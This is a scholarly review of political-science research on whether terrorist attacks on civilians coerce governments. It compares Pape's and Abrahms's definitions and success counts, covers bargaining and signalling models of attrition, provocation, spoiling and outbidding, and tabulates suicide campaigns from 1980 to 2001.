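# Terrorism against civilians as a means of coercing governments, and how often it succeeds

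## What counts as terrorism, coercion and success

Terrorism is violence by a non-state group against civilians, meant to influence an audience beyond the victims. That audience is usually a government and the public it answers to, and the group usually wants a change of policy, such as the withdrawal of troops from a territory, independence for a region or a different political system. Armed groups have fought colonial administrations, military occupations and elected governments in this way. For a long time, scholars wrote far more about why groups take up terrorism than about whether it gets them anything.

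The political scientists Robert Pape and Max Abrahms set the terms of the debate over whether terrorism works, and much of their disagreement is about what counts as terrorism and what counts as success. In *The Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism* (2003), Pape argued that groups turn to suicide attacks because the attacks work, with gains for the attackers' cause in about half of the completed campaigns he counted. In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), Abrahms replied that the listed terrorist groups he examined achieved 7 percent of their policy aims, that those which mainly attacked civilians achieved none, and that Pape had mistaken tactical gains and guerrilla victories for successful terrorism.

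### Civilians, soldiers and suspected informers

Alex Schmid and Albert Jongman surveyed researchers and found over a hundred definitions of terrorism (Young and Findley, *Promise and Pitfalls of Terrorism Research*, 2011). Most scholars now agree that terrorism involves using or threatening violence, in pursuit of a goal, to frighten people other than the immediate victims. Terrorism differs from genocide in that its intended audience is not the people it harms.

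Researchers disagree about whether the victims must be civilians. Young and Findley give the example of the USS Cole, an American destroyer bombed while refuelling in the port of Aden in 2000. The ship was a military target, but it was not taking part in a war, and the attackers wanted to reach an audience well beyond its crew. Young and Findley suggest running an analysis both with and without such cases. When they did this, the choice seemed to make little difference to which conditions predict attacks.

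It makes a great deal of difference to whether attacks succeed. Abrahms, in Cato Unbound's *Lumpers versus Splitters* (2010), lists the victories that people most often credit to terrorism: the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan in 1989, the American one from Lebanon in 1984 and the French one from Algeria in 1962. "Lumpers", who draw no line between terrorism and guerrilla warfare, count all three. "Splitters" like Abrahms count none, because he regards these as campaigns against military personnel. (Algeria is less tidy than that, since the insurgents there also bombed cafés.)

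A guerrilla campaign is violence by a non-state group aimed mainly at soldiers, police and officials. The word "mainly" matters because many groups attack both these targets and civilians. Pape reports that every suicide campaign he studied included attacks on foreign troops. The US State Department puts a group on its terrorist list if the group deliberately attacks noncombatants at all, so the list includes both guerrilla and terrorist groups. Abrahms classes a group as a guerrilla group if its attacks on military and diplomatic targets outnumber its attacks on civilians. Under that rule, a group that ambushed 300 patrols and bombed 200 markets would be a guerrilla group, and anything it won would count as a guerrilla success.

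Rebels also kill particular civilians whom they suspect of working with the government. When they kill a farmer because they think he passed information to the army, his neighbours learn that they can stay safe by keeping quiet. People can't learn this from a bomb in a market, which could kill anyone who happened to be there. Nearly all rebel groups kill suspected collaborators, so a definition of terrorism that included these killings would make nearly every rebel group a terrorist group and leave researchers with almost no other groups to compare them with.

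In *Is Terrorism Really a Weapon of the Weak?*, the political scientist Page Fortna defines terrorism as "political violence against public civilian targets to influence a wider audience", and counts only deliberately indiscriminate attacks. Thomas (2014), in *Rewarding Bad Behavior*, uses David Lake's broader definition, which covers irregular violence by non-state groups against any nonmilitary target for political ends. The murder of a mayor would count under Lake's definition but not under Fortna's, so two studies of civil wars can seem to contradict each other when they have counted different acts.

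### Punishment and denial

Coercion means using threatened or continuing harm to make an opponent change its behaviour. It differs from taking something by force because the opponent still has a choice. For example, an army coerces a government if it bombs the capital until the government hands over a province, but not if it overruns the province itself.

Pape separates two ways of doing this. Punishment raises the cost of resisting until it outweighs the value of the thing in dispute. Denial shows the opponent that it cannot win however hard it tries, so that fighting to a finish is pointless. A rough formula helps to keep them apart. Let V be the value a government puts on what it would give up, p the chance that it keeps this by fighting on, and C the cost it expects from fighting on. If giving way would end the harm, the government holds out as long as

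pV > C.

Punishment works by raising C, and denial by lowering p.

States that coerce other states can usually choose between punishment and denial, because the coercer is nearly always the stronger side. In terrorism, the coercer is the weaker side. Pape argues that a group that cannot hope to conquer the territory it claims has only punishment left. Its leverage then comes less from the damage already done than from the expectation of more.

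Such groups can do only a small amount of harm by the standards of war. Pape estimates that suicide attacks from 1980 to 2001 killed an average of 13 people each, excluding the attackers and September 11. A small C can outweigh only a small V, so Pape expects modest concessions at best, and none that affect a state's physical security or wealth.

His claim that denial is "impossible" for such groups is a little too strong. The Tamil Tigers, who fought for a separate state in Sri Lanka, held the island's northern and eastern coastal areas from 1990, which Abrahms scores as a partial success. Holding ground against an army is much closer to denial than to punishment. Pape also counts killing soldiers as punishment when it cannot lead to a meaningful victory on the battlefield, so evidence that punishment works does not by itself show that killing civilians works.

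### Groups, campaigns and pairings

To compute a success rate one needs something to count, and studies of terrorism have used three different things.

Some studies treat each group as one case. This is simple, but groups often have several aims. Abrahms in 2006 scored each declared aim separately, which gave him 42 cases from 28 groups.

Others count campaigns, each a series of attacks by one group, or by cooperating groups, for one declared purpose. Pape also requires the attacks to cluster in time, and he counts a new campaign when a group resumes after suspending its attacks. This gives sixteen campaigns in seven disputes. Groups sometimes suspend their attacks in response to a concession, which ends one campaign as a success and allows another to be counted if they resume. The number of cases therefore depends partly on the outcomes being measured. In *The Political Effectiveness of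 Terrorism Revisited*, Abrahms (2012) compared 125 campaigns by whether they struck civilian or military targets.

The remaining unit is the pairing of one government with one rebel group. A government at war with three groups appears in three pairings, and researchers can follow each one through time to see what the group obtains in the months after it attacks civilians. This unit suits the study of coercion, which is a relation between a particular group and a particular government. Young and Findley describe a mismatch between unit and theory as a common fault in the field. A dataset with one row per country per year can record that a country suffered forty attacks, but not who was demanding what from whom.

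### Four standards of success

A strict standard of success requires that the group achieve its full stated goal, such as independence. A looser standard requires only part of the goal. A still looser one requires only a concession, meaning any change in the target's policy towards what the group demanded, however small. The last common standard is whether the group survives, regardless of what the government does.

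Krause (2013), in *The Political Effectiveness of Non-State Violence*, distinguishes two levels of goals. Outcome goals are the political changes a group says it fights for, and organisational goals are what it needs for itself, such as recruits and money. The word "success" loses its meaning without some limit on which goals count. Abrahms (2013), in a reply to Krause, points out that terrorism harms civilians and spreads fear by definition, so it would succeed every time if those were the goals.

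An invented example shows how much the standard matters. Ten campaigns each demand that a government leave a province.

| Campaign | What the government did | Group still active ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left the whole province | Yes |
| 2 | Left half of the province | Yes |
| 3 | Gave the province a parliament and its own police | No |
| 4 | Released forty prisoners | Yes |
| 5 | Opened talks, which failed | Yes |
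| 6 | Lifted a ban on a newspaper | No |
| 7, 8 and 9 | Nothing | Yes |
| 10 | Nothing | No |

The success rate is 10 percent if only the full goal counts, 30 percent if half the province or home rule is enough, 60 percent if any concession is enough, and 70 percent if survival is enough. The rate also depends on whether we count campaigns or groups. If a single group ran campaigns 2, 4 and 5, counting each group once, by its best result, leaves eight cases. The rate for any concession then falls from 60 to 50 percent, while the rate for the full goal rises from 10 to 12.5 percent.

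Pape counts significant policy changes towards a group's major political goals as successes, even if they fall well short of its demands. He does so because he wants to explain why groups keep using suicide attacks, and a group choosing between methods cares which one gains more. Abrahms objects that such gains are tactical, and that a group has failed if its core demand goes unmet. He takes each group's stated aims as its real ones, grades outcomes as total, partial, limited or no success, and counts the first two as successes.

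Judging groups by their stated aims understates their success if they demand more than they expect to get, as people do in bargaining. Abrahms, quoting Pape, responds that terrorists mostly want what many others in their community want and differ in their belief that violence works. This answers the charge that their aims are eccentric, but it does not show that they would have refused to settle for less. In a few cases the aim itself is unclear. Abrahms notes that the al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigades, a Palestinian group, gave contradictory accounts of whether it wanted to destroy Israel or to found a state beside it.

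Success rates in large surveys also depend on how success is defined. *The effectiveness of terrorism*, a review of the literature, reports that 7 to 13 percent of groups achieve some or all of their stated aims, while 43 percent end by joining the political process. Some of the groups that laid down arms for politics presumably got something in return, which only some definitions would count as success. According to the review, Krause thinks most of the scholarly disagreement disappears once studies use the same definition and account for how they selected their cases.

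### Compared with what?

Even if everyone agreed on a definition, a unit of analysis and a standard of success, the success rate alone would not show whether attacking civilians helps. A 10 percent rate would make the attacks look useful if similar groups that spared civilians won 2 percent of the time, but counterproductive if those groups won 30 percent of the time.

Pape and Abrahms make other comparisons instead. Pape compares his success rate of about half with that of international military and economic coercion, which he says works less than a third of the time. Abrahms compares his 7 percent with the 34 percent he cites for economic sanctions. Both are comparing armed groups with states, which are far stronger and choose different disputes. Pape also compares what each cause gained before and after the turn to suicide attacks, and finds that it gained more afterward in nearly every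 dispute. This comparison is better because the group stays the same, but it doesn't account for timing. All of these groups began with guerrilla operations or other kinds of terrorism and turned to suicide attacks later, when the government may already have been tiring of the fight.

A selection effect is a distortion that arises because the groups that choose terrorism, or the cases that enter a dataset, differ from the rest. In a hypothetical set of 100 groups, half are weak and half are strong. Weak groups win a concession 10 percent of the time and strong ones 50 percent, whether or not they attack civilians. If 40 of the weak groups and 10 of the strong ones attack civilians, those 50 groups win 9 concessions, a rate of 18 percent. The 50 that spare civilians win 21, or 42 percent. Terrorism appears to reduce a group's chance of success, even though it has no effect in this example.

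The bias can also be upward. Pape argues that groups aim suicide campaigns at democracies because they think democracies give in easily. If they are right about their particular targets, the success rate will make the method look more effective than it is.

The choice of dataset also distorts the measured success rate. Collections of famous cases over-represent victories, so Abrahms used the State Department's list instead. But every group on his list was still active after 2001, so it could not include a movement that had achieved all its aims by 1960 and then disbanded.

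Krause suspects that the weakness of groups that use terrorism explains much of its poor record. Abrahms replied in 2013 that several studies already control for a group's size, age and outside support and still show that terrorism lowers the odds of a concession. He adds that voting studies and laboratory experiments support this finding. His reply is strong, but statistical controls account only for measured differences, and a group's desperation or discipline is hard to measure. Voters and experimental subjects are also not in the position of a government deciding whether to withdraw.

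Many researchers have therefore turned to civil wars. *Extremism and Terrorism* explains that all rebel groups in civil wars want to change the status quo and use violence, but only some use terrorism. Researchers can roughly compare the success of groups that use terrorism with that of groups that don't, which a success rate alone doesn't allow. However, this approach leaves out small cells that never manage to start a war.

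## Bargaining models of attacks on civilians

Governments and armed groups sometimes fight for decades and then settle on terms that both could have accepted at the start. Since fighting harms both sides, there is usually a deal that each would prefer to a long campaign of violence. Economists and political scientists have built models to explain why they fail to reach it. In most of these models, a group attacks civilians to change what somebody believes.

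### Why the two sides fight when both could gain

Suppose a government and a group dispute a territory worth 100. If they fight to the end, the government can expect to keep territory worth 70 and suffer losses worth 20, which leaves it with 50. The group can expect to gain territory worth 30 and suffer losses worth 10, which leaves it with 20. Any settlement that gives the group between 20 and 50 is better for both than fighting.

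Suppose the government doesn't know whether the group is this strong or so weak that it would settle for almost nothing. If the government offers 20, either kind of group accepts and the government keeps 80. If it offers nothing, it keeps 100 against a weak group but has to fight a strong one and ends up with 50. Offering nothing is better on average as long as the chance of facing a strong group is below 40 percent. At 30 percent, refusing gives the government an average of 85 rather than 80, but three times in ten it leads to a war that both sides would have given something up to avoid.

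In *The Strategies of Terrorism* (2006), Kydd and Walter argue that terrorism works as a costly signal, an act that a weaker or less committed group would not find worth copying. A strong group can't prove its strength just by announcing it, because a weak group would make the same announcement. Kydd and Walter draw on the political scientist James Fearon's work on the causes of war and give North Vietnam as an example. If saying "we're resolved" could have persuaded the United States to abandon the South in 1965, North Vietnam would have said it whether or not it was true, so it had to fight a long war to prove its resolve. The idea of costly signals goes back to Thomas Schelling's writing on bargaining in the 1960s. As Abrahms (2011) summarises it, escalation separates bluffers from the committed because it uses up lives and money and creates a risk of further escalation that the challenger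 doesn't fully control.

Two sides that know each other's strength perfectly can still fail to settle if one cannot trust the other's promise. Theorists call this a commitment problem. Under the 1998 Wye accord, Israel was to hand over another 13 percent of the West Bank, and Kydd and Walter report that some Israelis feared the Palestinian Authority would then resume its struggle from a better position. States can make such promises more believable by accepting outside monitors, sharing power as Colombia's Liberals and Conservatives did from 1957, or joining an international body, such as the European Union, that insists on the protection of minorities. A clandestine group has few of these options and can resume bombing at any time.

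Ghosh, Gratton and Shen (2013), in *Terrorism*, start with a group that threatens a single attack unless the government makes a concession. If the government refuses, attacking would only leave the group worse off, so a government that understands this ignores the threat. The same is true if the game is repeated a fixed number of times, because the group has no reason to attack in the last round, so it has none in the round before, and so on back to the first. The threat works only if the government thinks the group might be the kind that attacks even when doing so leaves it worse off, and the group can build that reputation by attacking.

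### Who learns what from an attack

Kydd and Walter distinguish five strategies by the audience whose beliefs the group wants to change.

| Strategy | Audience | What the group wants the audience to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Attrition | The target government | The group can go on imposing heavy costs |
| Intimidation | The population the group wants to control | The group can punish disobedience and the government can't stop it |
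| Provocation | The group's own community | The government is brutal and untrustworthy |
| Spoiling | The government and public negotiating with the group's moderate rivals | The moderates cannot or will not stop the violence |
| Outbidding | The group's own community | The group is more committed than its rivals |

One attack can serve several strategies. Kydd and Walter think the attacks of September 11 were probably part of both attrition and provocation strategies. This makes their scheme hard to test, because an American withdrawal would have looked like successful attrition, and the American invasion looked like successful provocation. To test either explanation, a researcher has to decide what the group was trying to do before looking at how the government responded.

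### Attrition

In an attrition campaign, the group inflicts harm to convince the government that it will inflict more later. Kydd and Walter expect this to work best against a government that cares little about the issue, faces constraints on retaliating and has a low tolerance for casualties. The United States withdrew from Lebanon after the bombing of the Marine barracks, and they think it had only a marginal interest there. By contrast, they think Israel is unlikely to leave East Jerusalem. Since the Marines were soldiers, the Lebanese case illustrates coercion but not terrorism.

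The formula pV > C, under which a government holds out, assumes that conceding would end the harm. A simple inequality, which is an illustration and not a published model, drops that assumption. Conceding costs the target v, and attacks cost it c per period. The discount factor δ is the weight the target gives to the next period relative to the present one, so attacks that go on indefinitely cost c + δc + δ²c + …, or c/(1−δ). The chance that conceding stops the attacks is q.

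If the target resists, it bears the whole of c/(1−δ). If it concedes, it pays v and still has a 1−q chance of bearing the attacks as well. It therefore concedes if

v < qc/(1−δ).

With v = 5, c = 1, δ = 0.9 and q = 0.8, the right-hand side is 8 and the target concedes. If the group turns to harsher attacks that double c to 2 but cut q to 0.2, the right-hand side falls to 4, below v, and the target refuses even though the attacks are twice as destructive.

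Doubling the harm still helps the group if q falls by less than half. At c = 2, the target gives way as long as q is above 0.25. q could fall as steeply as in the example if people who see civilians killed conclude that the attackers want to destroy them, a possibility researchers have tested by experiment. It could also fall that far if the group splits or its success encourages others. Kydd and Walter report that Israel's withdrawal from southern Lebanon in 2000 persuaded Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist group, that Israeli resolve was weakening. A government worried about encouraging others has to include attacks by every group that might be watching in q. This concern is the usual reason for refusing to bargain with hostage-takers at all.

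The inequality also assumes that the campaign never ends if the government resists. A government has much less reason to concede if it expects to defeat the group anyway. If the police have a 20 percent chance of breaking up the group in each period, the right-hand side falls from its original value of 8 to about 2.9, and the government refuses.

The size of v matters just as much. When a government is told to give up power, v is so large that hardly any amount of bombing would outweigh it. Of the 42 groups on the State Department's list in October 2005, Kydd and Walter count 31 that wanted to change a regime, 19 that wanted territory and 4 that wanted a change of policy, with some groups in more than one category. *Terrorism as War of Attrition* (Sánchez-Cuenca 2004) applies the attrition idea to the Basque group ETA and the Irish Republican Army (IRA), and limits its claims to terrorism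 in the name of national liberation.

Ghosh and colleagues, in a preliminary paper, model attrition between a group and a government that are each unsure of the other's type. The group may be "fundamentalist" and attack until the government gives up, or "normal" and weigh whether each attack is worth it. The government may be "tough" and never concede, or normal and open to persuasion. Each side revises its beliefs as it watches the other. A group with a reputation for being fundamentalist starts conflicts more often, while a government with a reputation for toughness is less likely to face a first attack. After that attack, however, the reputation no longer raises the government's expected payoff. If the group is more likely to be fundamentalist than the government is to be tough, a normal government can then expect to do no better than if it conceded immediately after the first attack.

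They also predict that religious groups, which they assume are more committed, fight short and frequent wars, while secular groups fight long and rare ones. Religious campaigns that regularly outlasted secular ones would count against this. A limitation that matters more for attacks on civilians is that the model assumes a concession always ends the conflict, so q is 1. It can therefore explain why a government delays a concession, but not why a government might refuse one because it thinks the conflict would continue anyway.

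Attrition theories generally predict more concessions when the stakes are small and the expected future harm is large. Evidence that governments gave up vital interests as readily as marginal ones would count against these theories. Evidence on severity is harder to interpret because harsher attacks raise c and may lower q, so the inequality is consistent with either more or fewer concessions. Researchers would need to measure q separately, for example by asking people whether they expected the attacks to stop. If most people did, and heavy attacks still won no concessions on a minor demand, attrition would be the wrong explanation.

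### Attacks as evidence of strength

The government in an attrition campaign has to guess how much harm the group can still do. Lapan and Sandler (1993), in *Terrorism and signalling*, model this guess, and Sandler and Arce (2003) describe the model in *Terrorism & game theory*. If the government knew the group's resources, it would concede at once to a group strong enough to force it to surrender eventually, and a weaker group would either give up or use all its resources at the outset. In the model, only the group knows its resources. The group attacks in the first of two periods, and the government revises its estimate of the group's strength, then either gives in or resists.

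Suppose a strong group has resources of 10 and a weak one has 6. Each unit spent on attacks does one unit of damage, and a concession would end the campaign but do the government 3 units of harm. A strong group spends 5 in the first period. A weak group can do the same, but it then has 1 left, while the strong group has 5. A government that resists therefore faces further damage of either 5 or 1. It should concede if it thinks that more than half of the groups that open with an attack of 5 are strong.

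A weak group can thus pass as strong if it can match the strong group's opening attack and if strong groups are common enough among those that attack on this scale. This is risky, because if the government isn't convinced, the weak group can carry out almost no further attacks. In Lapan and Sandler's model, the government surrenders to any group whose first attacks exceed a certain threshold. It sometimes regrets this when the group turns out to be weak, but it still prefers this to never surrendering. Good intelligence is valuable because it reduces this regret.

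The strong group in the example could prevent the weak group from copying it by opening with 6.5, which is more than the weak group has. It would keep 3.5, still enough of a threat to make a concession of 3 worthwhile for the government. Spending more than 7 would also prove its strength, but would leave too little to make that concession worthwhile.

Overgaard (1994), in *The Scale of Terrorist Attacks as a Signal of Resources*, finds a similar pressure toward larger attacks. In his model, groups want to soften the government's retaliation, which depends on how many resources the government thinks they have. High-resource groups therefore have to attack more heavily than they would if the government already knew their strength. He also finds outcomes in which attacks reveal nothing about resources and the government still softens its retaliation. A study that counts only policy concessions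 would leave out softer retaliation, the benefit these groups seek.

Arce and Sandler (2007), in *Terrorist Signalling and the Value of Intelligence*, describe a government that can't tell politically motivated groups from militant ones. It may concede to a political group that would not have attacked again, or refuse a militant group that goes on to attack at a higher level. In Arce and Sandler's *Terrorist Spectaculars* (2010), even a spectacular attack doesn't show the government how militant the group is, because different types of group carry out such attacks.

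Some groups may prefer to look weak. *Look like the innocent flower, but be the serpent under't* (Hendel, 2012) models a group that wants to grow and needs two periods to prepare a large attack. A small attack in the first period may reassure the government that the group lacks the means for a large one, so the government can spend more on counterterrorism after a quiet period than after a small attack. Hendel mentions German right-wing terrorists who killed foreign shop owners in the 2000s without publicly claiming responsibility at the time. Such behaviour is hard to explain as coercion, because a government can't give in to a demand that nobody has made.

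Signalling models predict that concessions follow unexpectedly large early attacks and are most common where governments know least about the group. Thomas considers a lesser outcome than a policy concession, the opening of talks, which had received little attention in research on civil wars. Signalling of strength would be a poor explanation if governments with detailed intelligence on a group's strength responded to new attacks as often as governments without it, or if governments held out through the large early attacks and gave way years later, having learned nothing new about the group's capacity.

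Even a fully convincing signal of strength shows only that the group can continue its attacks. This raises the government's estimate of future harm, but gives it no evidence that the group would stop after a concession.

### Provocation

A group using provocation wants the government to retaliate harshly and harm people who had no part in the attacks. The group's own community is often much more moderate than the group itself. Kydd and Walter give the example of ETA. For years, the Spanish state responded to ETA's attacks by repressing the Basque community at large, which turned many Basques against the government, including some who didn't condone the attacks.

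Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Eric Dickson, in *The Propaganda of the Deed* (2007), model what a community learns about the government from its response to attacks. Kydd and Walter, summarising a draft, explain that this depends on whether the government could have responded precisely. If it could have arrested the bombers but shelled their district instead, it has shown that it doesn't care about the people who live there. If it had no precise option, people learn much less. Government violence also makes the community poorer, which helps extremists compete with moderates.

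In another invented example, a government like this one has a 70 percent chance of caring about the community. A caring government overreacts to an attack in two cases out of ten, perhaps in panic, and an uncaring one does so in eight out of ten. A member of the community who reasons correctly would then put the chance that the government cares at 37 percent after an overreaction and 90 percent after a precise response. Provocation is therefore a gamble for the attackers, because a government that responds precisely can gain local trust.

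Governments may have good reasons to order a crackdown even when the group is trying to provoke one. A large operation may destroy the group or deter others, even if it angers moderates. Kydd and Walter add that voters can't see infiltration or shared intelligence, so an elected leader may choose a cruder response because it is visible. In Spaniel's *Rational Overreaction to Terrorism* (2019), the government doesn't know whether the group has its audience's sympathy, and weak groups sometimes attack to look strong. The government sometimes responds with a large operation to call a possible bluff, knowing that it might be overreacting. A crackdown may therefore have been a reasonable choice even if it ended up helping the group.

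Provocation is also dangerous for the group. Carter (2012) notes in *Provocation and the Strategy of Terrorist and Guerrilla Attacks* that states almost always have far greater resources than the groups that fight them. Kydd and Walter expect provocation to work only against governments capable of "middling levels of brutality". A government willing to commit genocide would destroy the community the group hopes to recruit from, and one that never punishes indiscriminately can't be provoked.

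Under a provocation strategy, the government would become harsher in the short run rather than make concessions, and any political gains for the group would come later, after its support has grown. *Do the Means Match the Ends* describes provocation as part of a long-term strategy of force, in which the group hopes to become strong enough to take what it wants. Attrition, by contrast, is meant to improve the group's bargaining position.

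The theory would fail if communities hit by indiscriminate reprisals mostly blamed the group for bringing the soldiers, or if careful responses produced as many recruits as brutal ones. Statements by the attackers are weaker evidence. Kydd and Walter quote Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, boasting in November 2004 that it had been "easy for us to provoke this administration". By then the United States had invaded two countries, and he had good reason to claim that he had planned that response.

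### Spoiling

Extremists who oppose a compromise can attack while moderates on their own side are negotiating one. In their earlier article *Sabotaging the Peace* (2002), Kydd and Walter treat the attack as a test of whether the moderates can control the extremists and are willing to do so. The government on the other side can't easily see how hard the moderates are trying, so it has to judge whether they would keep a deal by whether attacks occur.

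Their main result is that spoiling works best when the moderates look strong. Suppose, for illustration, that the government thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the moderates are sincere. Sincere moderates prevent 90 percent of attacks if they are strong, but only 20 percent if they are weak. Insincere moderates, strong or weak, make little effort and prevent only 10 percent. If an attack then happens, the government's estimate of the chance that the moderates are sincere falls to about 14 percent if they are strong, but only to about 57 percent if they are weak. An attack can therefore do much more damage to a peace process when the government believes the moderates could have prevented it.

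Kydd and Walter apply this to the Oslo peace process between Israel and the Palestinians. Hamas's attacks coincided with the ratification and implementation of agreements and increased before the Israeli elections of 1996 and 2001. Kydd and Walter argue that these attacks were especially effective after Yasser Arafat won the Palestinian election of 1996, because Israelis then saw him as popular and powerful enough to stop the violence and concluded that he didn't want to.

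Violence can also start because the government misjudges the moderates. Ghosh and colleagues extend their model to a case where the government does not know whether the opposition's political wing can easily suppress its armed wing. The government makes a small offer in the hope that the political wing is strong enough to enforce it. If the political wing is weak, conflict follows, and the government would have offered more if it had known.

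Making peace with moderates may increase violence even when it is the right policy. Ghosh and colleagues describe a 2005 model by Bueno de Mesquita in which the government grants moderates concessions in return for help against the extremists. The deal leaves the extremists in charge of what remains of the movement, and violence rises until one side loses. An increase in attacks after a concession is therefore weak evidence that the concession was a mistake.

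A successful spoiler prevents a concession, at least to the moderates. Researchers who measure success by concessions will therefore count its successes as failures, unless they notice that the group wanted the talks to collapse. The theory would be in doubt if attacks were no more frequent around negotiations than at other times, or if they derailed talks with weak moderates as often as talks with strong ones. The second test is more useful because extremists might attack around negotiations for many reasons, but few other theories predict that a stronger negotiating partner makes a peace process more fragile.

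### Intimidation and outbidding

A group using intimidation threatens people whose obedience it wants, such as mayors, police recruits or villagers who might help the army. Kydd and Walter expect intimidation where the state is weak, especially along the line between rebel and government territory, where nobody is sure who is in charge. Much of this violence is selective, so it falls outside the narrower definitions of terrorism. Intimidation should make the population comply, but it should not lead to any particular concession by the government. It has failed if people who have seen the threats carried out cooperate with the government as much as before.

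In outbidding, groups compete for the support of the same community. People can't tell whether a group would defend their cause or betray it, and an attack suggests that it will keep fighting. Kydd and Walter give three reasons why people might prefer the more militant group. A hard-line negotiator may get a better deal by rejecting poor offers. If the enemy would never compromise anyway, it is safer to have fighters in charge. And since holding office tempts leaders to accept a poor deal, supporters may choose someone more extreme than themselves to offset this. Kydd and Walter cite the rivalry between Hamas and Fatah, the largest faction of the Palestine Liberation Organization. They also cite the Shining Path in Peru, which took up arms in 1980 as other left-wing groups turned to elections.

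The government plays little part in this competition between groups. A group can gain recruits and standing from an attack that brings no concession, which could explain why some campaigns continue for years without any political result. Kydd and Walter suggest that governments can weaken the incentive by making concessions to nonviolent rivals, so that people see moderation bring results. If outbidding explains much terrorism, attacks on civilians should increase when new rivals appear and fall when groups merge or one of them wins. Outbidding would not explain a group without rivals attacking civilians just as often, or a community consistently withdrawing its support from whichever group had carried out the latest attack.

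## Counting the outcomes of suicide campaigns

Pape tried to find out how often governments give way to suicide attacks, in which the attacker kills himself to kill others. He regards these attacks as the type of terrorism most directed at coercion. A group that wants publicity or sympathy has reasons to limit the number of dead, whereas suicide attackers usually try to kill as many people as they can. Suicide attacks also reduce support for the group among moderates in its own community. Pape argues that a group willing to accept this loss of support must care above all about putting pressure on the government.

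### Pape's list of campaigns

Pape searched Lexis Nexis, an online archive of world news, for every suicide attack from 1980 to 2001, and left out those that states had ordered. He found 188, although the printed abstract has 187. An addition error may explain the difference, because he counts 179 attacks in campaigns and 9 isolated ones, but the campaigns in his table add up to 178. The attacks became more frequent, with 31 in the 1980s, 104 in the 1990s and 53 in 2000 and 2001 alone.

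Eleven of the sixteen campaigns had ended by December 2001. Four groups carried out these eleven: Hamas, the Tamil Tigers, the Lebanese Shiite movement Hezbollah and the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which fought for Kurdish self-rule in Turkey. Pape counts six of the eleven as successes.

| Campaign | Aim | Attacks | Killed | What the government did | Success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hezbollah against the US and France, 1983 | Make them leave Lebanon | 6 | 384 | Left completely | Yes |
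| Hezbollah against Israel, 1983–85 | Make it leave Lebanon | 6 | 96 | Left most of the country | Yes |
| Hezbollah against Israel, 1985–86 | Make it leave its "security zone" in Lebanon | 16 | 179 | No change | No |
| Tamil Tigers against Sri Lanka, 1990–94 | A Tamil state | 14 | 164 | Opened negotiations | Yes |
| Tamil Tigers against Sri Lanka, 1995–2000 | A Tamil state | 54 | 629 | No change | No |
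| Hamas against Israel, April 1994 | Make it leave Palestine | 2 | 15 | Left part of Gaza | Yes |
| Hamas against Israel, 1994–95 | Make it leave Palestine | 7 | 65 | Left part of the West Bank | Yes |
| Hamas against Israel, 1996 | Retaliate for an assassination | 4 | 58 | No change | No |
| Hamas against Israel, 1997 | Make it leave Palestine | 3 | 24 | Released a Hamas leader | Yes |
| PKK against Turkey, 1996 | Kurdish autonomy | 3 | 17 | No change | No |
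| PKK against Turkey, 1999 | Release of its jailed leader | 6 | 0 | No change | No |

The more destructive campaigns did no better than the others. The five failed campaigns involved 83 attacks that killed 883 people, while the six successful ones involved 38 attacks that killed 748. The Tamil Tigers killed 629 people between 1995 and 2000 and won no concessions, while Israel's withdrawal from part of Gaza followed two attacks that killed 15. This doesn't show that heavier attacks harden governments, since a campaign may last longer and kill more people because the government has already decided to refuse.

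### Why suicide might strengthen a threat

Pape gives three reasons why a suicide campaign should frighten a government more than other terrorism does. One is that the attacks do more damage, killing 13 people each on average, against less than one for terrorist incidents in general. Leaving out September 11, he says, they made up 3 percent of incidents but 48 percent of deaths. These percentages don't fit his other figures, since 188 attacks would be 4.5 percent of the 4,155 incidents he reports, and 13 deaths apiece would make up about three-quarters of the 3,207 deaths. On either set of figures, suicide attacks were much deadlier than the rest.

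His next reason is that an attacker's death is a convincing sign that more attacks will follow. The threat of prison or execution can't deter someone who already intends to die, though it might deter others who share a captured bomber's views. Groups make it more believable that others will follow by honouring dead attackers as martyrs and supporting their families. Finally, when a group breaks accepted limits, for instance by attacking targets that people had thought were safe, the government can be less sure that it will respect any others.

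However, the government is bargaining with the leaders who send the attackers, and those leaders usually stay alive. An attack shows the government that the group could find a volunteer, and perhaps that it could find more. Like other signals of strength, this gives no assurance that the attacks would stop after a concession. Pape does report that groups often suspended their campaigns after full or partial concessions, and that announced ceasefires usually held for at least some months, until the leaders decided to pursue goals they had not yet achieved.

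Pape argues that suicide attacks can win only modest goals. He points out that American bombers attacked 62 Japanese cities in 1945 and killed, by his figure, nearly 800,000 civilians, yet this conventional bombing did not make Japan surrender. No group in his study could do nearly as much harm. Governments gave way where little was at stake, as the United States did in Lebanon, but Sri Lanka refused to give up territory even though it lost more people to suicide attacks than Israel did. Some groups had concluded from moderate gains that larger campaigns would bring larger gains, and Pape warned in 2003 that they were likely to fail.

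*Do Terrorists Win?* (2016) raises the possibility that terrorism only "works" when political change is relatively easy to achieve. This could also explain the same pattern. If so, some of the governments that gave way might have done so under much milder pressure.

### Successes against soldiers and politicians

Pape regards three of his six successes as clearly due to coercion, and the American and French departure from Lebanon as the clearest. Ronald Reagan, the American president at the time, wrote in his memoirs that the United States could not stay and "run the risk of another suicide attack on the Marines". This is also the only case in which a group achieved the whole of its territorial aim. Of the 384 deaths, 299 were at the American and French barracks, and most of the others were at embassies. (One of the six attacks took place in September 1984, nine months after the date Pape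 gives for the end of the campaign.)

Israel withdrew from most of Lebanon in 1985 after attacks on its army posts and an allied militia. It kept a six-mile strip along the border for 15 more years, and another 16 suicide attacks in 1985 and 1986 did not force it out. Hezbollah and the Tamil Tigers also fought by other means, so Pape accepts that the contribution of their suicide attacks is open to question, but he maintains that the two groups' violence as a whole was decisive.

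The remaining case he considers clear is the Sri Lankan government's decision to negotiate. Chandrika Kumaratunga ran for president in November 1994 on a promise to talk to the Tamil Tigers and offer extensive devolution. Talks lasted until April 1995, but the government never conceded independence. In the suicide campaign before the talks, ten of the fourteen attacks were on the armed forces or the defence ministry and four were on politicians, including the Sri Lankan president and Rajiv Gandhi, a former prime minister of India.

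None of these three campaigns mainly targeted ordinary civilians, and most of the attacks would count as guerrilla warfare or assassination. Pape's case that killing civilians succeeds depends almost entirely on Hamas.

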